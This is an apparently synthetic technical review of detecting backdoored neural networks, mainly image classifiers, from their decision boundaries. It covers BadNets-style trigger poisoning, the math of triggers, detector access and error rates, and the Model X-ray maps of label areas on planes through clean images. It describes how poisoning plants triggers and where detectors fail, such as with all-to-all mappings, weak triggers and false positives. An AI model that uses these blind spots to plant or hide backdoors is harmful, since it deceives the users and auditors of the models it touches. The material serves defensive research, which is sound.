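# Detecting backdoored neural networks from their decision boundaries, and where detection fails

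## What a backdoored classifier is and what a detector can see

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration. The paper starts from the fact that many users pay a cloud service to train their networks, or download a finished model and adapt it. In both cases someone else has controlled the weights, and the user may check little beyond the accuracy.

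Most research on finding backdoors concerns image classifiers. One group of methods looks for traces of a backdoor in how a classifier divides its possible inputs among the classes. The reliability of these methods depends on whether every backdoor leaves such traces and whether clean models sometimes have them too.

### From an image to a label

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a class. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, measures 28 by 28 pixels and enters the network as 784 brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The outputs, called activations, feed the next layer. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, divide such a network into a backbone,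 which turns the image x into a vector of activations h (its features), and a head, which turns the features into one raw score per class. Where the head is a single linear layer, the score of class i, its logit, is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

with w_i the weights that the head has learned for that class and b_i a constant.

A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It doesn't change their order, so the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. If a traffic-sign classifier gives "stop" a logit of 5.0, "speed limit" 3.5 and "warning" 1.0, the label is "stop" and the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is 1.5.

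The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that get its label. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, so the two largest logits are equal there and the margin is zero. In feature space, a linear head gives a flat boundary between classes i and j, at the points where (w_i − w_j) · h + (b_i − b_j) = 0. In pixel space, the backbone makes this boundary curved and too complex to write down, and the practical way to locate it is to feed inputs to the model and record the labels. The inputs don't have to be photographs, because every possible array of pixels, including random noise, lies in some region. Several detectors use this fact.

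### A patch that changes the label

The simplest trigger is a small patch pasted over part of the image:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the clean image, p the pattern, and m a mask that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so x' equals the pattern inside the mask and the original image outside it. The patch can be tiny. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) used a 4 by 4 pixel square on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The square covered 1.6% of the image and switched the label 99.87% of the time. Other triggers blend a faint pattern into the whole picture or warp it slightly, so there is no small mask to find.

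Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors by poisoning the training data. They added copies of some training images with the trigger on them and the label changed to the target label, the class the attacker wants. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of such an attack. The poisoning rate is the number of altered training examples divided by the size of the training set. The attack success rate is the probability that a test image with the trigger added receives the target label. Many detection experiments set the poisoning rate at 10%, so a detector that does well may have been tested only on heavily poisoned models.

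On MNIST, Gu and colleagues built 90 backdoors with a single bright pixel as the trigger, one for every ordered pair of distinct digits. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell. The network failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a classifier of American traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker, the network classified between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs went from 90.0% to between 87.1% and 90.2%. The attack also worked with a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office. Testing on held-out data could not have exposed these backdoors, because the held-out images carry no trigger.

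Dirty-label poisoning, as in BadNets, gives the altered images wrong labels, which a person looking through the data might notice. Clean-label poisoning keeps the correct labels. Attackers can also edit the weights of a trained model without poisoning its training data.

Backdoors also differ in which classes they affect. An all-to-one backdoor sends triggered inputs of every class to a single target. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from chosen classes. An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target. In one version by Gu and colleagues, the network classified each triggered digit as the next digit up. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. The mapping matters for detection because many detectors search for one class that stands out from the rest.

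### Three questions for a detector

"Backdoor detection" covers three separate tasks. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences by when the defender intervenes, and the defender has a different question to answer at each stage.

*Is this training set poisoned?* Someone asking this has the training examples and is about to train a model or has just trained one. A good answer lists the examples to remove. Activation clustering is one method for finding them. It splits each class's training examples by the activations they produce and looks for a group that is separate from the rest. It doesn't work if the attacker edited the weights directly, because there are then no poisoned examples to find.

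A defender who wants to know whether a model is backdoored has typically downloaded a finished classifier and has never seen its training data. The answer is yes or no, ideally with the target label. If it is yes, the user can look for another model or try to repair this one. Detectors based on decision regions address this question, as does trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a small change that sends many inputs to one class.

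A defender can screen each input to a deployed model for a trigger. STRIP, for instance, overlays each incoming image with many clean ones and measures how much the predictions vary. If the predicted label never changes, the input is suspicious. Such screening can work very well on a given attack. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports catching more than 97% of inputs with a warping trigger on CIFAR-10 while stopping fewer than 1% of clean ones. But screening gives no warning before the attacker first uses the trigger, and because it runs constantly, it can reject ordinary inputs even when the model has no backdoor. On five such models, *IBD-PSC* (2024) found that its filter rejected under 3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but around 6% of ordinary German traffic signs.

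A "false positive rate" therefore counts models in one paper and images in another, and the two figures are not comparable.

### What the defender holds

Detectors differ in the access they need as well as in what they compute. The most demanding need the training data. Others need the weights, because they search using gradients, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, and computing those requires the whole network. Some need only the score for each class. The least a defender can have is the hard label, which is the name of the predicted class. Guo and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case for models inside devices or behind a cloud service.

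Detectors may also need two resources that are easy to overlook. The first is a set of clean images, collected independently and covering every class. In the comparison in *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that Neural Cleanse, the best-known form of trigger inversion, used 2,500 such images on CIFAR-10, while their own method, which maps decision regions from hard labels, used 60. The second is a set of reference models, some known to be clean and others known to be backdoored. MNTD, which trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart, used 1,024 of each. Preparing it for CIFAR-10 took about twelve hours, but it could then classify each model in a fraction of a second.

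| Detector | Question | Access to the model | Clean images, CIFAR-10 | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | training set | activations, with the training data | none | none |
| Neural Cleanse | model | weights | 2,500 | none |
| MM-BD, by Wang and colleagues | model | weights | none | none |
| MNTD | model | class scores | 2,500 | 2,048 |
| AEVA, by Guo and colleagues | model | hard labels | 400 | none |
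| Model X-ray, by Su and colleagues | model | hard labels | 60 | a small set, for the threshold |
| HTell, by Yu and colleagues | model | logits from the head | none | 570 |
| STRIP | input | class scores | a stock to overlay | none |

Every detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how large a score counts as suspicious. One solution is to compare the classes of a single model with each other, often using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. A few extreme scores barely change it. If ten classes score 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11 and 30, the median is 10 and the MAD is 1, so the last class is 20 MADs above the median. This method needs no other models, but it assumes that the target class is an outlier. An all-to-all backdoor can break that assumption because every class is a target.

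The alternative is to tune the threshold on reference models. HTell, the method of Yu and colleagues, needs no images because it feeds random vectors straight into the head, but its settings come from 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), which also aimed to reduce the computation needed for detection, used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. Wang and colleagues reject the use of reference models because a defender who has a clean classifier for the same task could simply use it and discard the suspect one. That argument is strong for a user with a single model, but weaker for the operator of a model repository, who can reuse a reference set across thousands of scans.

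A detector that needs little access to the model can still depend on many assumptions. Trigger inversion that searches over a mask and a pattern assumes that the trigger is a patch, and a classifier trained on reference models assumes that the real attack resembles those in its training pool. Wang and colleagues raise both objections, which apply regardless of how much of the model the defender can inspect.

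### Counting the errors

The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the suspicion score above which the detector flags a model. Suppose four backdoored models get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean models get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four backdoored models (75%) and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones (20%). Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only half of the backdoored models. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four but flags two clean ones.

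The AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the score tends to rank clean models above backdoored ones. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA ran from 2020, first scored its competitors on the probabilities they assigned to each model. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, teams then spent much of their effort calibrating probabilities, and the programme switched to AUROC. However, a user can't tell from the AUROC where to set the threshold or how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored.

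The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how rare backdoors are. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI built contained one. Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored models and only 426 clean ones, and report a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%, which amounts to just nine clean models flagged. At those rates, in a repository of 1,000 models where 10 have a backdoor, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 21 of the 990 clean models, so about two in three alarms would be false. If 500 of the 1,000 models had a backdoor, about 98% of alarms would be correct.

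A false alarm may lead a user to discard a good model or repair it unnecessarily. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a detector that triggers a repair step gave 12 false alarms on 48 clean models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average. Two older repair methods lowered accuracy by 20 to 31 points when applied to clean models.

False positive rates measured in the laboratory may also not hold elsewhere. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on public benchmark models that almost certainly contain no backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on house-number images, far more than its original paper had reported. The supposed triggers were large shapes, such as the outline of a bird or a figure 8, which a person could quickly dismiss but would have to inspect one by one. Reese and colleagues also call false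 positives a major issue throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can resemble a backdoored one.

A detector can flag a clean model because of how it was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models whose published false positive rate came entirely from models trained with one recipe. In a later run, two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5 to 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical clean size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

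## Why a backdoor changes the decision regions

A backdoored model labels clean images almost exactly as a clean model does, so a detector that examines decision regions depends on changes among inputs that ordinary test sets don't contain. There is reason to expect such changes, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image at the network's last layer.

### The condition a trigger has to meet

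Suppose the network has a linear head, so that class i has the logit z_i = w_i · h + b_i. A clean image has the features h, and the trigger changes them to h + d. The attack succeeds if the target class t beats every other class j by some margin Δ > 0:

(w_t − w_j) · (h + d) + (b_t − b_j) > Δ

Multiplying out splits the left side into a clean term, in square brackets, and a trigger term:

[(w_t − w_j) · h + (b_t − b_j)] + (w_t − w_j) · d > Δ

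The clean term is the target's lead over class j before the attacker adds the trigger. If j is the true class, this lead is negative, because the model classifies the clean image correctly. In the earlier traffic-sign example, the target, "speed limit", starts 1.5 behind "stop". The trigger term has to make up that deficit and add the margin for nearly every image, including those the model classifies most confidently.

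Training can enlarge the trigger term by changing the backbone to lengthen d, by turning w_t towards d, or by turning the rivals' weights away from it. Yu and colleagues, who use the same derivation, include the biases in the trigger term, since a higher b_t also helps the target win. But a higher b_t favours the target on clean images too, so preserving clean accuracy limits how high it can go. The weights are less constrained because, according to earlier findings that Yu and colleagues cite, d is nearly orthogonal to the features of clean images, so d · h is close to zero. A component of w_t along d therefore has a large effect on triggered images and almost none on clean ones.

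Training increases the component of w_t along d. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* derives the update for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Each triggered training image adds a multiple of (1 − p_t)(h + d) to w_t, where p_t is the model's current probability for the target. A clean image of another class subtracts a multiple of p_t h. These updates oppose each other along the ordinary features, but clean images subtract almost nothing along d, so the weight there increases until p_t is close to 1 on triggered images and their updates fade.

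### An example with two features

Take a network with two classes and only two features, h_1 and h_2, each between 0 and 1. Clean images all have h_2 = 0 and differ only in h_1. The trigger sets h_2 to 1. The target class wins if

0.5 − h_1 + a h_2 > 0

where a is the weight that the head has learned for h_2. With a = 0, the trigger does nothing. The boundary is a vertical line at h_1 = 0.5, and the target owns 50% of the square of possible features.

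With a = 1, the boundary becomes the slanted line h_1 = 0.5 + h_2. Along the bottom edge of the square, where the clean data lie, every label stays the same. Along the top edge, every input is classified as the target, because 1.5 − h_1 is positive for every possible h_1. The backdoor therefore always works, and the target region now covers 87.5% of the square, leaving the other class only a small triangle in the bottom right corner. A weaker backdoor would still enlarge the target region, because a must exceed 0.5 to capture every triggered input, and at a = 0.5 the region already covers 75% of the square.

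The slanted boundary also brings the target region closer to clean inputs. For a clean input of the other class at h_1 = 0.9, the shortest way into the target region without the backdoor is to lower h_1 by 0.4. With a = 1, a diagonal move of 0.28 is enough. Su and colleagues' maps of real models show the regions around clean images shrinking and the target's region growing. They attribute both changes to a shortcut of this kind.

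However, a backdoor can work without enlarging the target's region much. Suppose the network predicts the target class if h_1 is below 0.5 or h_2 is above 0.95. Clean inputs again keep their labels and every triggered input is classified as the target, but the target's region covers only 52.5% of the square. The shortest path to it from the clean input at h_1 = 0.9 is still 0.4. A linear head on these two features couldn't produce this region, because its boundary has a corner, but a head with several layers could. Training therefore tends to enlarge the target's region, but a backdoor doesn't logically require it. Some attacks without a general trigger change the label only in a small region around individual inputs, and the argument for an enlarged region doesn't apply to them.

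The two versions differ in how far a triggered input can move before it loses the target label. If h_1 = 0.9 and h_2 starts at 1, the input loses the label when h_2 falls to 0.4 with the slanted boundary, but at 0.95 with the narrow strip. Researchers can test this on real models by perturbing triggered images and checking when the label changes.

### Which directions the trigger uses

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove a general version of the first half of the example. They consider linear classifiers and clean data that occupy only some of the available dimensions. The attacker's trigger is a fixed shift at right angles to all the clean data. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, a classifier that fits the training set perfectly will, with high probability, label new clean inputs accurately and give new triggered inputs the target label. The number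 of poisoned examples required doesn't grow with the size of the clean set, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. Manoj and Blum attribute the weakness to spare capacity, meaning a classifier's freedom to label irrelevant inputs arbitrarily while staying correct on clean data. They also describe learning problems without this freedom, in which no backdoor can succeed.

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, but much less in some directions than in others. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for linear models trained with squared error on two bell-shaped clouds of data. In these models, the learned weight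 is greatest when the trigger points in the direction in which clean data vary least. The paper reports the same pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned.

Flynn and colleagues also varied the strength α of the trigger in the training data while keeping the test-time trigger fixed. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the learned weight along it is approximately

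Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls, because very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough. The two-feature example behaves similarly. If the trigger set h_2 to 5 instead of 1, a weight just above 0.1 would capture every triggered input, and the target would own only about 55% of the original square. The size of the mark therefore depends on the strength of the trigger and on how far from the clean data the detector looks.

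In real networks, the mark a backdoor leaves also varies. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* compares the last-layer parameters of several backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In three of them, the target class had clearly larger weights than the other classes. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target's weights were not larger, but its bias was the largest. In other models, only part of the weight distribution looked unusual. A detector that checks a single statistic, such as the average weight, would miss some of these models. This is one reason some detectors feed random vectors to the head and record which class scores highest.

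### How stable the label is around triggered images

In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) measured the distance from images to the decision boundary. They added random noise to estimate each image's certified radius, the radius of the largest ball around the image in which the label stays the same. On each of five datasets, they averaged the radius over 200 clean images and over 200 triggered images for each of six triggers. Triggered images had the larger average in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset and trigger. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average was 0.015 for clean images and 0.875 for images with a white square as the trigger.

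The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on German traffic signs, which averaged 0.239, compared with 0.308 for clean images. As a result, a detector that Rajabi and colleagues built to flag inputs at an unusual distance from the boundary scored 0.12 against this trigger when it had access to labels alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The size of the differences is uncertain because several triggers produced an average of 0.893 with almost no spread, which suggests the estimate had reached its ceiling.

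Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested the narrow-strip picture more directly. A common intuition was that a triggered image still lies close to its original class, so the surface around it should be uneven. To measure this, they made 250 noisy copies of each image and computed the entropy of the predicted labels:

W = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of copies that receive label k. W is 0 if every copy gets the same label and about 0.69 if the copies split evenly between two labels. Triggered images had lower W than clean ones, the opposite of what the intuition predicts. On CIFAR-10, W was also lower in networks where the trigger worked more reliably (correlation −0.77). A test based on W almost perfectly separated batches of images with a working trigger from batches without one (AUROC 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images).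 However, the CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers because Grosse and colleagues stopped training them at about 60% accuracy.

Both experiments are evidence against very thin regions around triggered images, but random noise is a weak test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise with a total length of 1 typically moves it only about 0.02 along any single direction. A region could be narrow in the direction that removes the trigger and still pass this test. Stability around triggered images also doesn't show that the target class occupies more of the space elsewhere, which a defender without the trigger would have to measure.

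Stable predictions around an input aren't specific to backdoors either, because even a clean model has patterns that override the rest of the image. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to produce a candidate trigger for every class in clean and backdoored models. Each candidate made the model assign every training image to the chosen class, and the test based on W flagged all the candidates as backdoors.

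### Other patterns that reach the target

With the slanted boundary, any change that raises h_2 far enough reaches the target, whatever the change looks like in pixels. Real backdoored models might likewise respond to patterns that the attacker never used. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that such alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. They planted four kinds of trigger in two network architectures, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes), with a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%.

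They define a backdoor direction in feature space from the average features of the same images with and without the trigger:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

A defender would have to recover the original trigger before computing this direction. The argument depends on three assumptions: the trigger moves most images roughly along d, the target's weights have a large component along d, and most small disturbances leave a triggered image's label unchanged. If these hold, any other change that moves the features along d should also favour the target. The abstract calls this a proof, but the paper contains no theorem and relies on these assumptions and its experiments.

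Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean images along d. The target class's average probability rose from about 7% to nearly 100% once the features had moved as far as the trigger moves them. Moving the features towards those of genuine target-class images might have the same effect, but they don't report that comparison.

Abad and colleagues then searched for a small change to each image that raised the target's score and moved the features along d. Each colour value could change by at most 32/255 of its range. The search reached the target more than 90% of the time in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, network and trigger. They present guiding the search along d as a way to separate paths through the backdoor from ordinary adversarial examples, which are small computed changes that can also fool clean networks.

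The evidence doesn't establish that separation. The paper first describes the backdoor region as part of the target's region in feature space, but later defines it as the whole of that region. Under the later definition, every successful adversarial example lies in the backdoor region, and so does a genuine photograph of the target class. An ordinary search that ignored d did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 comparisons on ResNet-18 at the same limit. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the ordinary search succeeded on 99.89% of images and the guided search on 99.78%. The guided changes aligned more closely with d, but the guided search had rewarded that alignment.

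The most useful control would be to run both searches on clean models, but Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, which succeeded about as often as chance would predict. They also computed their alternative triggers separately for each image, so these triggers are closer to adversarial examples than to a reusable patch.

The paper's results on repaired models have the same gap. Two repair methods, BAN and NAD, reduced the original triggers' success on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%. The guided search still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images, somewhat below the over 90% reported in the introduction. Suppressing one trigger therefore doesn't protect a model against other changes. But a clean model might be equally vulnerable after the same repair, so the search's success doesn't show that the backdoor survived.

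Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, computed adversarial images for a smoothed version of each classifier, picked out conspicuous patches by eye, and pasted them onto other images. On a classifier with five classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the best patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger of the same size. A small user study on TrojAI models included clean classifiers as a control. Patches that five participants made in this way succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6% on clean ones.

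This is better evidence that a backdoor makes a model respond to a family of patterns, although it covers only patch triggers. It is also compatible with what Grosse and colleagues found on clean models, because Neural Cleanse has no fixed limit on the size of its patterns, while Sun and colleagues kept to the size of the original trigger. Clean models can have overriding patterns too, so the useful difference between clean and backdoored models may be the size of the change needed.

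A short path to the target class may not be the shortest path out of a clean image's region. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes that produce any wrong label. On clean CIFAR-10 models, the wrong labels were spread evenly across classes. On backdoored models, at least 40% were the target label, whichever class was the target. They also prove that a substantial part of such a change points along the trigger for a linear classifier that separates the clean data by a wide margin.

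Abad and colleagues ran the same kind of search and found the target among the least common wrong labels. With a warping trigger on CIFAR-10, which Mu and colleagues had also tested, only 1.03% of the changed images received the target label. That backdoor was weak, with an attack success rate of 60%, but even with a patch trigger that worked 97% of the time, the changed images were no more likely to receive the target label than other wrong labels. It is unclear why the two studies disagree. The two-feature example can't explain it because it has only one boundary, whereas in a model with ten classes another class may still be closer than the enlarged target region. A defender who follows only the nearest boundary can therefore miss a backdoor that a separate search towards each class would reach.

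## Measuring label areas on planes through clean images

If a backdoor enlarges the target label's region, a defender may be able to find that region without knowing the trigger. Model X-ray, the detector by Su and colleagues, searches planes in the input space. The defender picks three clean images, maps the labels the model assigns on the plane through them, and measures how much of the map each label covers.

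### Drawing the map

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) devised this way of plotting decision regions in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They wanted to know whether a network retrained from different random starting weights ends up with the same boundaries, and they weren't studying backdoors.

Treat the three images x_1, x_2 and x_3 as lists of pixel values. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 then describe their plane:

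v_1 = x_2 − x_1 and v_2 = x_3 − x_1

e_1 = v_1 / ‖v_1‖

e_2 = u / ‖u‖, where u = v_2 − (v_2 · e_1) e_1

Subtracting (v_2 · e_1) e_1 removes the part of v_2 that points along e_1. Every point on the plane is x_1 + a e_1 + b e_2 for some coordinates (a, b).

For example, the three-pixel images x_1 = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), x_2 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and x_3 = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) lie on a plane with axes e_1 = (1, 0, 0) and e_2 = (0, 1, 0). With x_1 as the origin, their coordinates are (0, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.3). The smallest rectangle around them is 0.4 wide and 0.3 high. Somepalli and colleagues plot this rectangle with a margin of a tenth on each side. Su and colleagues extend it by a factor of 5 in both directions along each axis. If that means adding five widths on the left and right and five heights above and below, the map runs from −2 to 2.4 along e_1 and from −1.5 to 1.8 along e_2, and has 121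 times the area of the rectangle.

They then lay a grid of 100 by 100 points over the map, turn each point back into an image and record the label that the model gives it. Twenty maps require 60 images and 200,000 queries, and take 36.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model on one graphics card. Using a 60 by 60 grid, or only five maps, made detection slightly worse. Adding random noise or small adversarial changes to the images broke up the regions slightly but had minimal effect on detection, so the images don't have to be perfectly clean.

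Only about 83 of the 10,000 grid points fall inside the rectangle around the images, and about half of those fall inside the triangle that the images form. Nearly all of each map is therefore outside the triangle, although the paper's abstract describes the maps as lying within convex combinations of three images, which would put them inside it. Many of the points also aren't valid images. In the example, the top right corner of the map is (2.6, 2.0, 0.2), but brightness runs only from 0 to 1. A service that takes ordinary image files would reject these points or clip them to the valid range, and clipped points no longer lie on the plane.

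### Why the map extends so far

The two-feature example from the previous section shows why the map should extend beyond the clean images. All clean images in that example had h_2 = 0, so a plane drawn through them in feature space would reveal nothing. Suppose instead that h_2 varies between 0 and 0.05 among clean images. A map that extends five widths beyond them reaches h_2 = 0.3, where the slanted boundary has moved from h_1 = 0.5 to 0.8, giving the target label a larger area. Extending the map towards negative h_2 doesn't cancel this gain if the network uses ReLU, a common activation function whose outputs can't be negative.

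The method therefore works only if clean images vary at least slightly in the trigger's direction, or if the backbone produces unusual features for inputs this far from any photograph. Su and colleagues compared extension factors of 3, 5 and 8 on CIFAR-10 and found that three of their seven attacks left abnormal regions only over a larger range, which fits this account. A larger factor can improve detection of those attacks, but it also moves the measurement further from real images.

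### Two scores and a target label

Both scores start from the share of the map that each label covers. Let p_m be the fraction of grid points with label m. The first score is the Rényi entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

H = (1 / (1 − α)) · ln Σ p_m^α

Su and colleagues set α, the order of the entropy, to 10. If five labels cover 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 of a map, H is about 1.32. If one label covers 0.85 and three others cover 0.05 each, H is about 0.18. Su and colleagues average H over the 20 maps and treat a low average as suspicious. Their threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.873.

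Because of the tenth power, the largest share dominates the sum. H always lies between −ln p_max and −(10/9) ln p_max, where p_max is the largest share. If a map's entropy is exactly 0.873, its largest label therefore covers between 42% and 46% of it. The score depends almost entirely on the largest region, so a backdoor that enlarged several regions moderately would have little effect on it.

The other score measures the share of the map covered by the three images' own labels. Su and colleagues expect a backdoor to shrink it. Suppose the images show a frog, a ship and a dog, each of those labels covers 5% of the map, and "airplane" covers the remaining 85%. The area score is 0.15, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.184, so the model looks backdoored. If one of the images were an airplane, its label would add 85% and make the same model look very clean. To prevent this, the score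 leaves out any label that covers more than half of the map.

After flagging a model, the defender identifies the target label as the one with an abnormally high average share over the 20 maps. Su and colleagues plotted models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and the target's share reached 80% to 90% in some cases. This step works only for all-to-one backdoors.

### How much clean models differ

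A detector of this kind has to distinguish the effect of a backdoor from the ordinary differences between clean models. Somepalli and colleagues measured those differences near real images. They trained each type of network five times on CIFAR-10 and counted how often two of the resulting models gave the same label to the same point. They did this for 500 sets of three images, with 2,500 points on the plane through each set.

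Pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD, the standard training algorithm, agreed on 83.74% of points. Their test accuracy was about 95%, so models that perform equally well on photographs can still label about one in six points on these maps differently. Agreement was lower for two designs that process images as patches, a small vision transformer (75.13%) and MLP-Mixer (66.51%). Training with Adam, another common algorithm, lowered agreement to 79.81% for ResNet-18 and 69.55% for the transformer.

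These figures limit how much noise there can be in the detector's scores. If two models disagree on 16% of the points, the share of any one label can differ by at most 16 percentage points between them, and by less if the disagreements cancel out. But Somepalli and colleagues measured agreement on maps that barely extend past the images, and agreement could be higher or lower on the much larger maps that Su and colleagues use.

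Decision boundaries also depend on the type of network. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18, all had similar boundaries. In one set of maps, the transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Regions were most fragmented in simple fully connected networks. Fragmentation also increased sharply when a network was just large enough to fit its training data and 20% of the labels were wrong. So a clean model's map can look unusual because of the network's design or the quality of its data.

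Points far from real images pose a more direct problem, because one label can dominate that part of the input space even in a network without a backdoor. Somepalli and colleagues also drew maps through images of random pixels and through photographs with their pixels shuffled, and found large, uniform regions. One clean convolutional network, DenseNet, labelled all the random-pixel inputs "bird", while the transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile".

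They also prove that a sufficiently smooth network must behave in this way. Let f be an output between 0 and 1 for images with n pixel values, and suppose that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖ for all images x and y. A small L means that the output changes slowly. On an image of uniformly random pixels, f then lies within t of its median value with a probability of at least

1 − (L / (πt√n)) · exp(−πnt² / L²)

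The lemma as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the proof supports only π. CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072, so for L = 10 and t = 0.2 the probability is at least 99.4%. For L = 50 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also covers only random images within the valid brightness range, and many points on an extended map are outside that range.

Su and colleagues' clean models show a moderate concentration of this kind. One group of clean CIFAR-10 models had an average entropy of 1.081, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten equal shares. On a single map with that entropy, one label would cover between 34% and 38% of the area. The detector therefore depends on how much further a backdoor raises an already large share.

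### Results on seven attacks

Su and colleagues paired each of four datasets with a different network. For each pair, they trained 20 clean models and 20 models for each of seven attacks, using different random seeds, for a total of 640 models. The triggers ranged from the visible patch of BadNets to nearly invisible changes that differ from image to image. Every backdoor was all-to-one, and the attacks that poison training data altered 10% of it.

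| Dataset and network | Entropy score: average AUROC | Entropy score: worst attack | Area score: average AUROC | Area score: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 0.890 | 0.740 | 0.892 | 0.747 |
| German traffic signs, MobileNet-V3-Large | 0.985 | 0.942 | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-34 | 0.911 | 0.746 | 0.980 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-10, ViT-B-16 | 0.879 | 0.725 | 0.944 | 0.878 |

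The area score was clearly better than the entropy score on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-10, and the two were about equal on the other datasets. The entropy score did worst against TrojanNN, an attack that designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly, on three of the four datasets. The area score did much better against TrojanNN on CIFAR-100 (0.997, compared with 0.746 for the entropy score), so the enlarged target region and the shrunken clean regions don't always appear together.

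These AUROC values are imprecise because each comes from 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. An AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so in the worst CIFAR-10 results the detector could be fairly good or only a little better than guessing. All seven attacks were also compared with the same 20 clean models, so a few unusual clean models would affect every column.

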